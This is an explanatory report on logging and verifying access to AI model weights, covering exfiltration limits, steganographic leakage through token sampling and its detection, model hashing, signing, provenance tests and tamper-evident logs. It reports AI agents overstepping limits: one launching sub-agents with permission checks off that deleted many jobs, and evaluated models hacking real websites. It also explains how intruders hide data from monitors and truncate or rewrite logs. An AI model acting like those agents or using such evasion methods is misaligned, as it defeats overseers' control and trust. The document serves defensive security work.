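An incident at Anthropic, retold on rud.is, shows why launches and deletions need a record that doesn't depend on the person doing the work. An employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off, and those agents weren't monitored either. One of them deleted many jobs, and the incident was discovered only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm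 this because it has no record of what the agent did. A scheduler log could have shown which account deleted which jobs, though probably not why.

Recording at network exits works even if a thief has got past every other check. Equipment at the edge of the data centre records the number of bytes leaving and their source, destination and time. It usually cannot read the contents, because traffic is encrypted, and it often identifies a machine rather than a person. It does not record traffic that stays inside the data centre. The value of the record depends on where the sensors are, as it does with the Defense Department's CENTAUR system.

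A company may also be wrong about which routes lead out of its network. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticised Anthropic for failing to notice that models in an evaluation had unintended internet access and that they hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out through a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. Any outgoing traffic from a supposedly sealed test environment is a fault, so this is one of the few places where a very simple alarm would work.

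Limiting outgoing bandwidth slows the theft of model weights because the files are so large. A 1-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, so copying it out takes about 22 hours through a connection capped at 100 million bits per second, and a little over nine days at 10 million. That gives security staff time to read the log and cut the connection. The cap has to apply to the whole site, because an intruder who controls 10,000 machines, each with its own allowance of 10 million bits per second, could copy the model out in 80 seconds. A thief can also shrink the file to a quarter of its size before sending it by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, usually with some loss of quality.

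Physical drives bypass the network. Computers can block portable drives or record when someone connects one, but software cannot record a person pulling a disk out of a machine that is switched off. The company therefore also needs serial numbers, a register of who moved each disk, door records and regular stock counts. Encryption makes a missing disk much less serious if the key was not on it.

### Two-person approval

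With two-person approval, nobody can open the weights on their own authority. One person requests access to a particular checkpoint for a stated purpose. If a second person approves, the system issues a permission that expires after, say, an hour. The log records both names. The key service itself should check for the second approval, because an administrator can alter a check that runs on an ordinary machine, a risk that Schulte's snapshot illustrates.

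Requiring a colleague to approve each access forces a dishonest employee to recruit or deceive that colleague. This works poorly if the approver sees only a button marked "approve" and presses it thirty times a day. People also cannot approve every access by a machine, since serving machines may start at any hour and in large numbers. In practice, people approve a standing rule for those machines, and that rule needs at least as much scrutiny as an individual request. A rule that still grants access after it has expired would be a serious finding.

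Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes two-party approval for access to weights among ten security controls. According to rud.is, the others include limits on outgoing bandwidth, a list of programs that machines may run, hardware security keys, restrictions on cloud storage locations, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud identities, and central monitoring for anomalies. Most of these controls could also produce useful log entries.

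An outsider can't judge how well Anthropic's controls work, because the public version redacts caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. The published text would look the same whether two-party approval covered all staff or exempted a group of administrators. Anthropic may be right to keep the weak points from attackers, but a director should see all the caveats, especially the exemptions. Anthropic designed these safeguards against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, and openly says that they do not cover sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. It adds that no leading AI developer has safeguards that do.

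### Access that copies no file

Someone can use a model, or even steal it, without leaving a copy event in any storage log. An engineer with debugging rights can inspect the memory of a machine that has loaded the weights. Someone with permission to change the serving code can alter the model's behavior without touching the checkpoint. The audit log should therefore also record interactive sessions and code changes.

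A log of access to weights does not record ordinary use of a model. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at outside vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model. The Next Web reports that they could reach several models, including Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks, and that nobody took any weights. A log of access to weights would correctly have had no entry for the contractors. An overseer who wants to know who used a model, or who collected its answers to train an imitation, also needs a log of requests.

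Serving machines are the hardest case because they must hold the weights while constantly sending text to strangers. An intruder who controls one could hide the weights in that text. Rinberg and colleagues worked out how to detect this and how much could escape detection.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software uses a random number to pick one. An intruder can make the pick instead, choosing among plausible tokens so that the sequence encodes a piece of the weights for an accomplice posing as a customer. Hiding a message this way is called steganography. If it is done carefully, the replies read normally, so a filter that looks for strange text will miss it.

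The defence works because the random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that determines all of them. With the same model, prompt and seed, an uncompromised machine produces nearly the same reply every time. The API server, which sits between customers and the serving machines, logs each prompt, reply and seed, along with the versions of the model and the code. An isolated verification server then takes a random sample of these records and runs the same model on them. Because it already has the reply, it can check all the tokens in one pass, which takes much less computing than generating them. It estimates how likely an uncompromised machine was to pick each token, and security staff investigate replies that deviate too far.

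The verifier cannot require an exact match, because small rounding differences between runs occasionally change a token. An intruder can therefore hide data only in the choice among tokens the verifier would accept. If it would accept *k* different tokens at some position, that choice carries at most log₂ *k* bits, which is zero for one acceptable token and one bit for two. The sum over all positions is the most that a reply can leak.

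In the experiments, about 2% of positions allowed more than one token. If each of those allowed two, a 1,000-token reply could leak 20 bits, compared with about 16,000 if nobody checked. This is a simplification, and Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder might find prompts with more such positions.

They tested the method on 500 prompts from a public collection of chats, using four openly available models of 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5% of the information could get out undetected, which slows theft by a factor of at least 200. In their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model through "1000Gb" of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. These figures are right if "Gb" means gigabytes, which fits the 1 terabyte of daily traffic they assume elsewhere. The abbreviation normally means gigabits, and at 1,000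 gigabits (125 gigabytes) a day, the theft would take eight days even without the method in place.

Their false-positive rate also appears as both 10⁻² and 10⁻² percent. On a million honest tokens, that is the difference between up to 10,000 false alarms and up to 100. A security team could cope with 100 much more easily, so a company should measure the rate on its own traffic before relying on the method.

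Checking a sample of messages can be enough. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. The method assumes that the intruder cannot predict which messages will be checked, control the random numbers, send signals through the timing of replies, or steal the hardware. It also assumes that the verification server is honest and does not leak the weights itself. Every message that leaves must appear correctly in a trustworthy, tamper-evident log, so the method cannot replace one.

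For that log, Rinberg and colleagues suggest separate ledgers for inference records and model checkpoints. Each would be a Merkle tree, a structure that combines the hashes of all its entries into a single value. The serving machine would hash whatever it loads and check that the hash is in the right ledger. Other systems would keep the hashes they encounter and check later that the ledgers still contain them, so an attacker would have to compromise many systems at once. With separate ledgers, an overseer can check which model produced an answer without opening the customer's conversation. The serving machine's own check provides limited assurance because the scheme assumes that an intruder may control that machine, so the scheme has to rely mainly on the API server's record.

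Commercial systems may also be less predictable than the ones in the tests. When Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, the replies branched at about 5% of points. In a similar trial with a Llama model on their own machines, the rate was 0.2%. More branching gives an intruder more room to hide data in the replies, so the factor of 200 is promising but may not hold outside the laboratory.

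### Eleven months of missing records at Anthropic

Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that detect and block requests for help with biological weapons. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have caught.

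Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and Anthropic wrote that many of the vendors could not have screened out even fairly unsophisticated attackers. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

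The flags were never created, but Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and could review them. It had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

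Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. That seems reasonable, though it rests on one model's reading of a vast number of messages. The company also revisited its February risk report, which had not considered these platforms, and raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low.

An access log could fail in the same way as Anthropic's log of classifier flags, which covered conversations rather than access to weights. For eleven months, that log contained no flags from the contractor platforms. If Anthropic had signed it every evening and deposited a hash with an outside reviewer, every check would still have passed, because signatures and hashes can't supply missing entries. Anthropic could reconstruct part of what it had missed only because it also had transcripts, which did not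 depend on the same flag.

A single setting should therefore never control both a safeguard and the record of that safeguard. When someone exempts a person, platform or program from logging, the exemption needs an owner, an approver and an end date, all recorded in a log that the exemption does not affect. With an end date, a flag created for internal use would have come up for renewal, and someone would have had to explain why it applied to 50,000 outside contractors.

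Anthropic wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A director at any AI company could respond by asking for a list of every current exemption from weight-access logging. If the company can't produce one, a log with no suspicious entries is weak evidence that nobody took the weights.

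## Identifying which model was touched

The log entry has to show which model Ben copied, but a storage system records only the path of the file it read. A path doesn't reliably identify a model, because anyone with permission to rename files can give one model's path to another. Ben could rename the company's best unreleased model "old_test_3" before copying it, and a director reading the log would then think an administrator had backed up an abandoned experiment.

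Logging the file's hash would expose the renaming, because the hash depends only on the contents. But changing one bit in a terabyte file gives a completely different hash, so hashes can't show that two files are nearly identical. Companies change their weight files constantly, mostly for good reasons. Ben could convert the checkpoint from 16 bits per number to 4 and copy the resulting file, which would be about 250 gigabytes and have a hash nobody at the company had seen before.

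Outside evaluators also need to know exactly which model they are discussing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems keep changing. It argues that findings should lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. If an audit report includes the tested model's identifier, a reviewer can check the access log to see whether the serving machines still load that model.

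### An identifier that survives a new division of the files

A model's weights consist of tensors, which are named tables of numbers. A large model has hundreds or thousands of them, divided for convenience among many files called shards. If an engineer repacks 30 large files as 200 small ones, every file hash changes even though the numbers in the model stay the same.

It is better to hash the tensors. Safetensors, a widely used file format, makes this easy because each file begins with a list of its tensors' names, shapes, number types and positions, as *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) explains. A company could then build an identifier as follows:

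1. For each tensor, hash its shape, number type and values together.
2. Write down each tensor's name and hash, sorted by name. This list is the manifest.
3. Hash the manifest. The result, the root hash, identifies the model.

Here is a toy model with three tensors, before and after an engineer repacks it. The hashes are invented and much too short.

| Tensor | Shape | Hash | Old location | New location |
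|---|---|---|---|---|
| embed | 4 × 2 | a1 | File 1 | File 1 |
| layer1 | 2 × 2 | 7c | File 1 | File 2 |
| output | 2 × 4 | e9 | File 2 | File 3 |

The manifest reads "embed a1, layer1 7c, output e9" in both cases, so the root hash is the same. If someone changes one number in layer1, that tensor's hash changes to, say, 52, and the root hash also changes. Comparing the two manifests shows which tensor changed.

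A tensor's hash should cover its shape as well as its values, because the same twelve numbers form a different tensor when arranged as 3 × 4 instead of 2 × 6. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes hashing each tensor and combining the hashes in a Merkle tree, but its formula covers only the values. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that an individual can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it expired in October 2026.

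During training, a single tensor may be split across dozens of machines, each of which saves its own piece, so the company has to define the hash on the whole tensor or on fixed-size pieces. Training checkpoints also contain working values that are needed for training, but a thief could run the model without them. These values should have a separate manifest.

At 1 gigabyte per second, hashing a 1-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes, or under a minute with 20 processors working in parallel. The company can do this once, when it saves the checkpoint, and keep the file in storage that blocks later changes. A register links each root hash to a description of the model, and the logging system copies the root hash into every access event. Anyone who can edit the register can disguise a model, so edits need the same controls as changes to the list of approved software. Occasional rehashing would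 show whether the stored files still match their root hashes.

The manifest also helps reviewers interpret partial reads. The file header gives each tensor's position, so reviewers can work out which tensors an account has read and what share of the model those tensors make up. Manifests can reveal codenames and model sizes, so an outside reviewer might receive only the root hash.

### Model signing

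Software publishers have signed their programs for decades. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a specification for signing AI models, called OMS. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signing program lists every file in the model with its hash and signs the whole list. One signature can therefore cover the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer. To verify the model, the recipient checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the list.

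OMS keeps the signature in a separate file. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), defends this choice by arguing that putting signatures inside models would mean adapting an ever-growing number of file formats. *CryptoTensors* (2025) instead extends the safetensors format so that the file's header holds signed information about its keys and access rules. A key server checks those rules before it releases the decryption key. This design could be useful for an access log because the key server could copy the model's identity from a signed header into the log entry, but it ties the company to one format.

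The OMS software doesn't yet provide the tensor-based identifier described above, so a company that wants tensor hashes will have to add them itself. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the package's documentation, mentions tensors as a possible unit of hashing, but the software supports only files and parts of files. Repacking a model therefore invalidates its OMS signature. The package listing still classed the software as "alpha" in October 2025, although Google had presented version 1.0 as the first stable release.

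Model signing has spread faster than signature checking. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI, and OpenSSF says it has also brought OMS to Google's model hub, Kaggle. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that enforcing the signatures when a serving system downloads a model is still manual. Two formats for listing a product's components, SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6, are not much help either. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared them and found no clear place in either for a signature bundle, a root hash for the model's directory, or the method of quantization.

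OMS mainly protects people who download a model from someone else. An access log also has to deal with insiders, so the timing of the signature matters. CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. It also recommends checking the signature just before loading the model. Google adds that the training infrastructure itself must be trustworthy. An intruder who controls the training job can make it produce a valid signature on anything.

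Google recommends signing through Sigstore, a service that can tie each signature to the identity of a developer or an automated job and records the signature in a public log. A company that doesn't want to disclose its secret checkpoints can use the software with a private Sigstore installation instead.

### Quantization and format conversion

Quantization stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory. A simple version divides each weight by a common scale and rounds the result to a whole number. With a scale of 0.1, the weights 0.31, −0.12 and 0.48 become 3, −1 and 5. To run the model, a program multiplies these by 0.1 and gets 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5. The quantized model usually gives much the same answers, but its stored bytes are different throughout, so none of its tensor hashes match the original's.

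If converting a model to another file format leaves its numbers the same, the file hashes change but the tensor hashes don't. Converters often rename tensors, though, which changes the root hash. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) repeated the conversion of a small Qwen model to GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers. The converter version that the publisher had used reproduced the published file exactly. A newer version produced identical tensor data but different metadata, so comparing file hashes would have raised a false alarm.

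To keep the link after quantization, the company needs a signed derivation record. For Ben's 4-bit copy it might contain:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Parent | Root hash of the 16-bit checkpoint |
| Operation | Conversion to 4 bits, with the precision chosen for each tensor |
| Code | Hash of the conversion program, with its version and build settings |
| Other inputs | Hash of the calibration file, which guides the rounding |
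| Machine and job | Processor type; job launched by Ben |
| Child | Root hash of the 4-bit model |

The conversion service should sign the record, since Ben has a stake in what it contains. A search for everyone who touched the original model can then follow the record and return Ben's copy of the child as well. Sharif's draft contains a similar record, which lists the hashes of the parent, the child and the conversion tool, along with the size of the rounding errors in each layer.

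### Checking a record by repeating the work

A signature on a derivation record proves who made the statement. To check whether the statement is true, a reviewer can repeat the conversion and compare the result's hash with the child's.

Liu and Tsai looked at whether outsiders can do this for public models. Of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on the model hub Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 contained usable files. None recorded the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings behind the conversion program, and only 19 named the program's version. The original weights and any calibration data were available more often, for 148 repositories under a generous rule and 111 under a stricter one.

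Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories whose publisher had disclosed more than most. The published instructions were enough for one file. After supplying two missing details, they reproduced seven of the eight on ordinary x86 processors and five on Arm processors. The first detail was the precision used for each tensor, which the label "Q4_K_M" does not determine. The second was whether the processor may multiply and add in a single step, which rounds the result once instead of twice. They could not reproduce the eighth file with any of the six configurations they tried. It came from an older version of the program, which adapts to the processor of the machine it is built on.

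Switching off the combined step made the output identical on the two platforms compared, for all four kinds of quantization in that test. It raised the model's prediction error by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from noise. The calibration file was harder to reproduce. A new one calculated from the same text matched none of the original's 186 entries exactly, and although the differences were tiny, using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A company therefore has to keep the calibration file itself, because the instructions for making it aren't enough to reproduce it exactly.

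The count of zero out of 198 reflects what volunteers and companies publish. It shouldn't discourage an AI company, which controls its own conversion machines and can save the program, settings and calibration file for each conversion. An outside reviewer could then ask for a repeat run on an isolated machine and receive only the resulting hash, without seeing the weights.

If exact repetition fails, a reviewer might accept a child that is close enough to the expected result. Sharif suggests rejecting quantized models whose errors exceed a set limit. Closeness is strong evidence that a file is a version of a particular model, which may be all that matters to a director who wants to know what Ben copied, but it is weak evidence that nobody tampered with the model on the way.

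Liu and Tsai demonstrated the second problem. Honest builds of their 1.5-billion-parameter model differed enough to hide about 2 million small random edits, just under 0.2% of the affected weights. A targeted attack needed far fewer edits. Small changes to the numbers for one word made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and every change stayed below the detection threshold. A similar attack worked on a second prompt but failed on a third. Exact repetition would have caught all of these edits. It would not catch bad behaviour planted in the parent model, because an honest conversion of a corrupted model also reproduces exactly.

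Training is much harder to repeat than conversion. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the answer. If a machine keeps three significant figures, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Large models run on many processors, and the order in which they work depends on the load and the hardware. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and produced 80 different replies. In training, each step starts from the previous step's weights, so small differences can grow.

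Special software can make a model's answers exactly repeatable on fixed hardware, and similar measures can do the same for training, usually with some loss of speed. The larger obstacle is money, since nobody will spend tens of millions of dollars repeating a training run to check a log entry. A reviewer could repeat short stretches between saved checkpoints, but this is unlikely to catch a single act of tampering. If one stretch in 1,000 was tampered with, repeating ten at random would find it only 1% of the time. Liu and Tsai reached the same conclusion about checking samples of a quantized file.

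How far a training run's derivation record can be trusted depends mainly on how it was made. The job scheduler should write the record automatically from the checkpoint and code it loaded, and hardware attestation can support the record on machines that allow it. A record that a researcher types in afterwards is weaker evidence because it is the researcher's own account.

### Fine-tuning, merging and tests of kinship

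Fine-tuning means training an existing model, the parent, further on a narrower set of examples. It can change every tensor, but many methods freeze part of the model, and the frozen tensors keep their hashes. If two models' manifests share one large tensor hash, the models almost certainly have a common ancestor. Another method leaves the parent unchanged and stores the changes in a small extra file called an adapter. The adapter can't run without its parent, so whenever a job loads them together, the log entry should include both names.

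Merging combines several models, for example by averaging their weights, so the new model's hash matches none of its parents' hashes. The derivation record lists each parent. Together, these records form a family tree that lets a reviewer find every access to a model or any of its descendants. CoSAI supports this by asking for a new signature after each retraining, fine-tuning, distillation or quantization, with links back to the models that went into it.

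Someone who makes a child model in secret will not write a record for it. The official weight store can refuse files that have no record, but a researcher may be able to save the model on a local disk instead. If investigators find an unknown model on a seized drive or published online, they need statistical methods to identify its parent.

If investigators hold both sets of weights, they can compare them number by number. Training normally starts from random values, so models with separate origins have largely unrelated weights, while a lightly fine-tuned copy stays very close to its parent. A careful thief can defeat a direct comparison by reordering the network's units along with their connections, which rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so a serious test has to account for reordering. The company can run the test internally and give a reviewer the similarity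 score.

A suspect model often runs on somebody else's servers, so investigators can see only its answers. Two provenance tests from 2026 address this situation. According to *Stemma* (2026), tests based on particular replies become unreliable when the suspect's owner changes the instructions, the way the model is served or the model itself. Stemma reduces the varied wording of replies to a limited set of decisions, then tests whether the suspect has inherited the source model's pattern of decisions. A fine-tuned model often keeps small details of that pattern which a separately trained model is unlikely to reproduce. In trials across several model families and kinds of adaptation, Stemma distinguished related models from unrelated ones better and more consistently than earlier methods.

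Anyone considering accusing an employee or a competitor also needs to know how often a provenance test is wrong. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for offering no provable control over their errors. Its test looks for a candidate parent that resembles the suspect model significantly more than expected, sets that candidate aside, and repeats the search until no such candidate remains. This produces a set of likely relatives, so the method suits merged models with several parents. The user chooses the permitted rate of false attribution in advance.

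At a 5% error rate, a company that tests 200 unrelated models should expect up to ten false attributions. Lowering the rate generally means missing more true relatives, and a test can only identify models on the candidate list. These tests are good for deciding which file to investigate, but unlike a derivation record with a job number, they cannot show who made the copy or when.

### Checking which model produced an answer

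A serving log may also record that a machine loaded one model when it ran another, either by mistake or because the operator wanted to save money. Karvonen and colleagues mention evaluations of Kimi K2 as served by outside companies, in which some versions were only 61–72% similar to the reference on a rough measure of tool use.

Their method, DiFR, uses the same comparison as the one Rinberg and colleagues applied to hidden weights. It checks whether replies fit the claimed model, including its precision. Each possible token's total is the model's score plus a random amount fixed by the seed, and the highest total wins. The verifier measures how far the token in the reply falls short of its own winner:

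*difference = (total for the verifier's token) − (total for the token in the reply)*

If the verifier's highest-scoring token has a total of 7.20 and the token in the reply has a total of 7.15, the difference of 0.05 is probably due to rounding. A difference of 4 would be suspicious. The verifier averages these differences over many tokens because a model with slightly wrong settings still picks the expected token most of the time.

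Karvonen and colleagues tested three openly available models of 8 billion to 30 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts, with about a million tokens for each configuration. DiFR detected 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999, measured at a false-positive rate of 1%. AUC measures how well a test separates two groups, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's working memory in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

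The test works best when the verifier uses the same hardware and software as the serving machine. With mixed processors, DiFR still detected 4-bit quantization of the largest model, but not reliably a small increase in the randomness of its answers. One honest implementation differed so much from the others that Karvonen and colleagues excluded it from the main comparison. They reasonably let users decide whether such a difference counts as noise or a fault.

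A second version of the method compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal calculations and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization. But the serving machine has to save those snapshots, and they can't prove that it sampled its tokens correctly from the model, because someone could write any text and run the right model over it afterwards to produce matching snapshots.

DiFR requires a copy of the weights, so an outside reviewer would normally rely on a verification server inside the company. The reviewer could choose the replies at random and receive their scores. This is enough to test whether the identifier in a serving log is correct, provided that someone independent has checked the server. Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove the need for that check, but they are still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes per token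 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The student learns to behave like the teacher without receiving any of its weights. The two models' manifests may share no hashes, and a comparison of their weights may find no relationship.

Inside a company, a derivation record can cover distillation. The job that generates the student model's training answers has to load the teacher model, so the scheduler can record the teacher as the student's parent and "distillation" as the operation. A reviewer should treat the student as a descendant of the teacher, since a researcher who was not allowed to copy the teacher might still take a good student model out of the company.

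Outsiders can distil a model through its public interface without touching the weights. Sharif cites a case from February 2026 in which three AI laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with a leading model. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach, so a limit on each account would probably have missed the activity. To detect the pattern, the company must log the account, time, model identifier and volume of text for each request, and someone has to group accounts that share payment details, network addresses or similar prompts.

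Tests on a suspect model's answers are less useful for identifying distilled models than fine-tuned copies. A student may pick up the teacher's habits, and a strong resemblance would be a good reason to search the request log. But Stemma tests for fine details that separately trained models seldom reproduce, and a student that started from its own random weights is also unlikely to reproduce them. A negative result therefore would not clear the student's developer, and a positive one could have an innocent explanation, since models also learn from public web pages that contain other models' writing.

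The table compares the methods for each kind of change.

| Change | Does an exact hash survive? | Does a derivation record suffice? | What does a statistical test add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repacking into different files | Yes for tensors and the root; no for files | Not needed | Nothing |
| New format, same numbers | Yes for tensors; not for files, and the root changes if tensors get new names | Yes | Nothing |
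| Quantization | No | Yes, and a repeat run can confirm it if the company saved every input | Links an unrecorded copy to its parent; DiFR detects it in a model's answers |
| Fine-tuning | Only for frozen tensors | Yes, if the scheduler wrote it | Evidence of kinship when the record is missing |
| Merging | Usually not | Yes, with every parent listed | A set of likely parents |
| Distillation inside the company | No | Yes, with the teacher as a parent | At most a hint |
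| Distillation by outsiders | No | No, because the company never sees the training; it needs a request log | A reason to search the request log |

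## Linking log entries so that later changes show

A log entry may correctly record who accessed which model, but it isn't reliable evidence if someone could have edited it since. Keeping a hash of the whole log somewhere safe would expose an edit, but it wouldn't show which entry had changed, and checking one entry would mean rehashing all of them. Cryptographers have found better methods, which build hashes into the log itself. These methods differ mainly in how much an attacker has to control to change past entries unnoticed.

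### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it. If *eₙ* is entry number *n* and *H* is the hash function, then

*hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)*

where *h₀* is a fixed starting value such as zero. Here is a chain of four entries, with invented hashes of two characters.

| No. | Entry | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Ana reads the checkpoint | 00 | 4b |
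| 2 | 11:00 A serving machine loads it | 4b | d2 |
| 3 | 14:00 Ben copies it to a portable drive | d2 | 91 |
| 4 | 16:00 Carla removes Ben's permission | 91 | 3e |

If Ben changes the name in entry 3 to Ana, the hash of that entry becomes, say, c8. Entry 4 still contains the old hash, 91, so anyone who recomputes the chain can see where it breaks.

But if Ben controls the whole log, he can repair the break. He writes c8 into entry 4 and computes a new final hash, perhaps 5a. The chain now passes a check even though it contains a false entry. A laptop could do the same for a million entries in seconds. The change can be detected only if someone has kept the old final hash, 3e, out of Ben's reach. With a hash chain, protecting that one short value is enough to detect later changes to a log of any length.

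The newest entry is the easiest to change undetected, because no later entry contains its hash. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a prototype log for the actions of AI agents and tampered with it at ten positions among 10,000 events. A plain chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only the changes to the final event.

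Linked records of this kind go back to *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991), which proposed a way for inventors to prove when they had written something down without trusting the service that stamped it. A client sends the service a document's hash, and the service returns a signed certificate containing a sequence number, the time, the client's identity, the hash and linking data from the previous certificate. The service can't insert a backdated document later, because other clients already hold the certificates that should have contained its hash. Haber and Stornetta thought the only possible fraud was to build a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

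Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* describes an easier fraud, in which a dishonest service needs the help of only one client. They start a branch at an old certificate, attach the backdated document there, and let later genuine requests extend the branch. The client prepares by having meaningless documents stamped from time to time, so that the owner of the old certificate already expects that client to come next. Each branch passes inspection on its own, so only someone who sees both can detect the fraud.

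Publishing the latest hash widely makes it much harder to change older entries undetected. The company Surety has run a chain based on Haber and Stornetta's work since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020) includes 2018 photographs of the chain's latest hash at the time, printed in *The New York Times*. To hide a change to an entry made before then, Surety would have to replace that newspaper in every library that keeps it.

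### Keys that the machine destroys

An AI company can't publish a hash after every entry, so the entries made since the last published hash are always exposed to tampering. Forward security protects those entries against an intruder who takes over the logging machine. It relies on a message authentication code (MAC), which resembles a hash but requires a secret key, so only someone with the key can compute or check it.

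Bellare and Yee were the first to define the property that such a log needs, according to Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*. The best-known design is from 1998, by Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. Slightly simplified, it works like this:

1. Before the log opens, the logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret key, *A₁*.
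2. For entry *n*, the logging machine extends the hash chain to *hₙ* and computes a MAC of *hₙ* with the key *Aₙ*.
3. It computes the next key, *Aₙ₊₁ = H(Aₙ)*, and destroys *Aₙ*.

Suppose an intruder takes over the machine just after entry 100, when the only key it holds is *A₁₀₁*. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so the intruder can't recover *A₁₀₀* or any earlier key, and can't compute valid MACs for altered versions of the first 100 entries. The trusted machine still has *A₁*, from which it can derive every key and check every entry. Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry under a key from the same sequence, so the intruder can't read the older entries either.

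The intruder can control what the machine records from entry 101 onwards, and cryptography cannot prevent this. An intruder who gets in before the machine has replaced the key for entry 100 can forge that entry too.

The design assumes that the machine destroys its old keys, which a virtual machine may not do. If an administrator saves a snapshot that includes the machine's memory at entry 50, the snapshot contains the key for entry 51, from which the administrator can derive every later key. Joshua Schulte's method would therefore defeat a forward-secure log on the same kind of machine, unless the key was in separate hardware that snapshots don't capture.

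The reviewer also has to check every MAC, even though the latest one covers the whole chain. Ma and Tsudik point out that an intruder with the current key can alter old entries, recompute the chain and put a valid MAC on the end. The old MACs no longer match, but a reviewer who checks only the last one won't notice until the trusted machine has received the full log and checked each entry.

Whether the log protects against tampering by management depends on who holds *A₁*, because anyone with that key can forge the entire log. If the company's own security department keeps the key, the log gives no such protection. An outside custodian could hold it instead, but could then forge entries too. Digital signatures with changing private keys avoid this problem, because an outside reviewer can check them with a public key that can't create new signatures. However, management could still forge the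 log if it secretly kept a copy of the starting private key.

### Removing the last entries

An intruder usually wants to remove the newest entries, which record the break-in. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, a log of 100 entries with the last four deleted looks like a valid log of 96. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack. The trusted machine can detect it only if it has the log's expected length.

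To make a log's expected length known, a company can have the logging machine write a closing entry whenever it shuts down properly. The machine can also add a numbered entry every minute, even if nothing has happened, so that a log that stops at 03:12 looks suspicious at 03:14. An intruder can still blame a crash for the gap, which is as ambiguous as a gap in the CENTAUR records. Ma and Tsudik object that entries at a fixed rate waste computing and storage on a busy or very small machine, but one extra entry a minute is no burden for an AI company.

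Their remedy is to combine each new authentication code with a single running value and erase the separate codes. Nitro, a logging system that Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues presented in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025), combines them using XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Suppose three entries have the four-bit codes 1010, 0110 and 1101. The running value is 1010 after the first entry, 1100 after the second and 0001 after the third. To hide the removal of the third entry, the intruder must restore the running value to 1100, which requires the erased third code. Real codes are 64 bits or longer, so guessing one is impractical.

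A single combined value shows that someone has altered the log but not where. Saving the running value now and then would help narrow down the location, but an intruder could restore an old saved value and delete everything after it. Nitro therefore encrypts the saved values with keys that it then destroys. An auditor who holds the starting secrets can find the last saved value that matches and rely on the entries up to that point.

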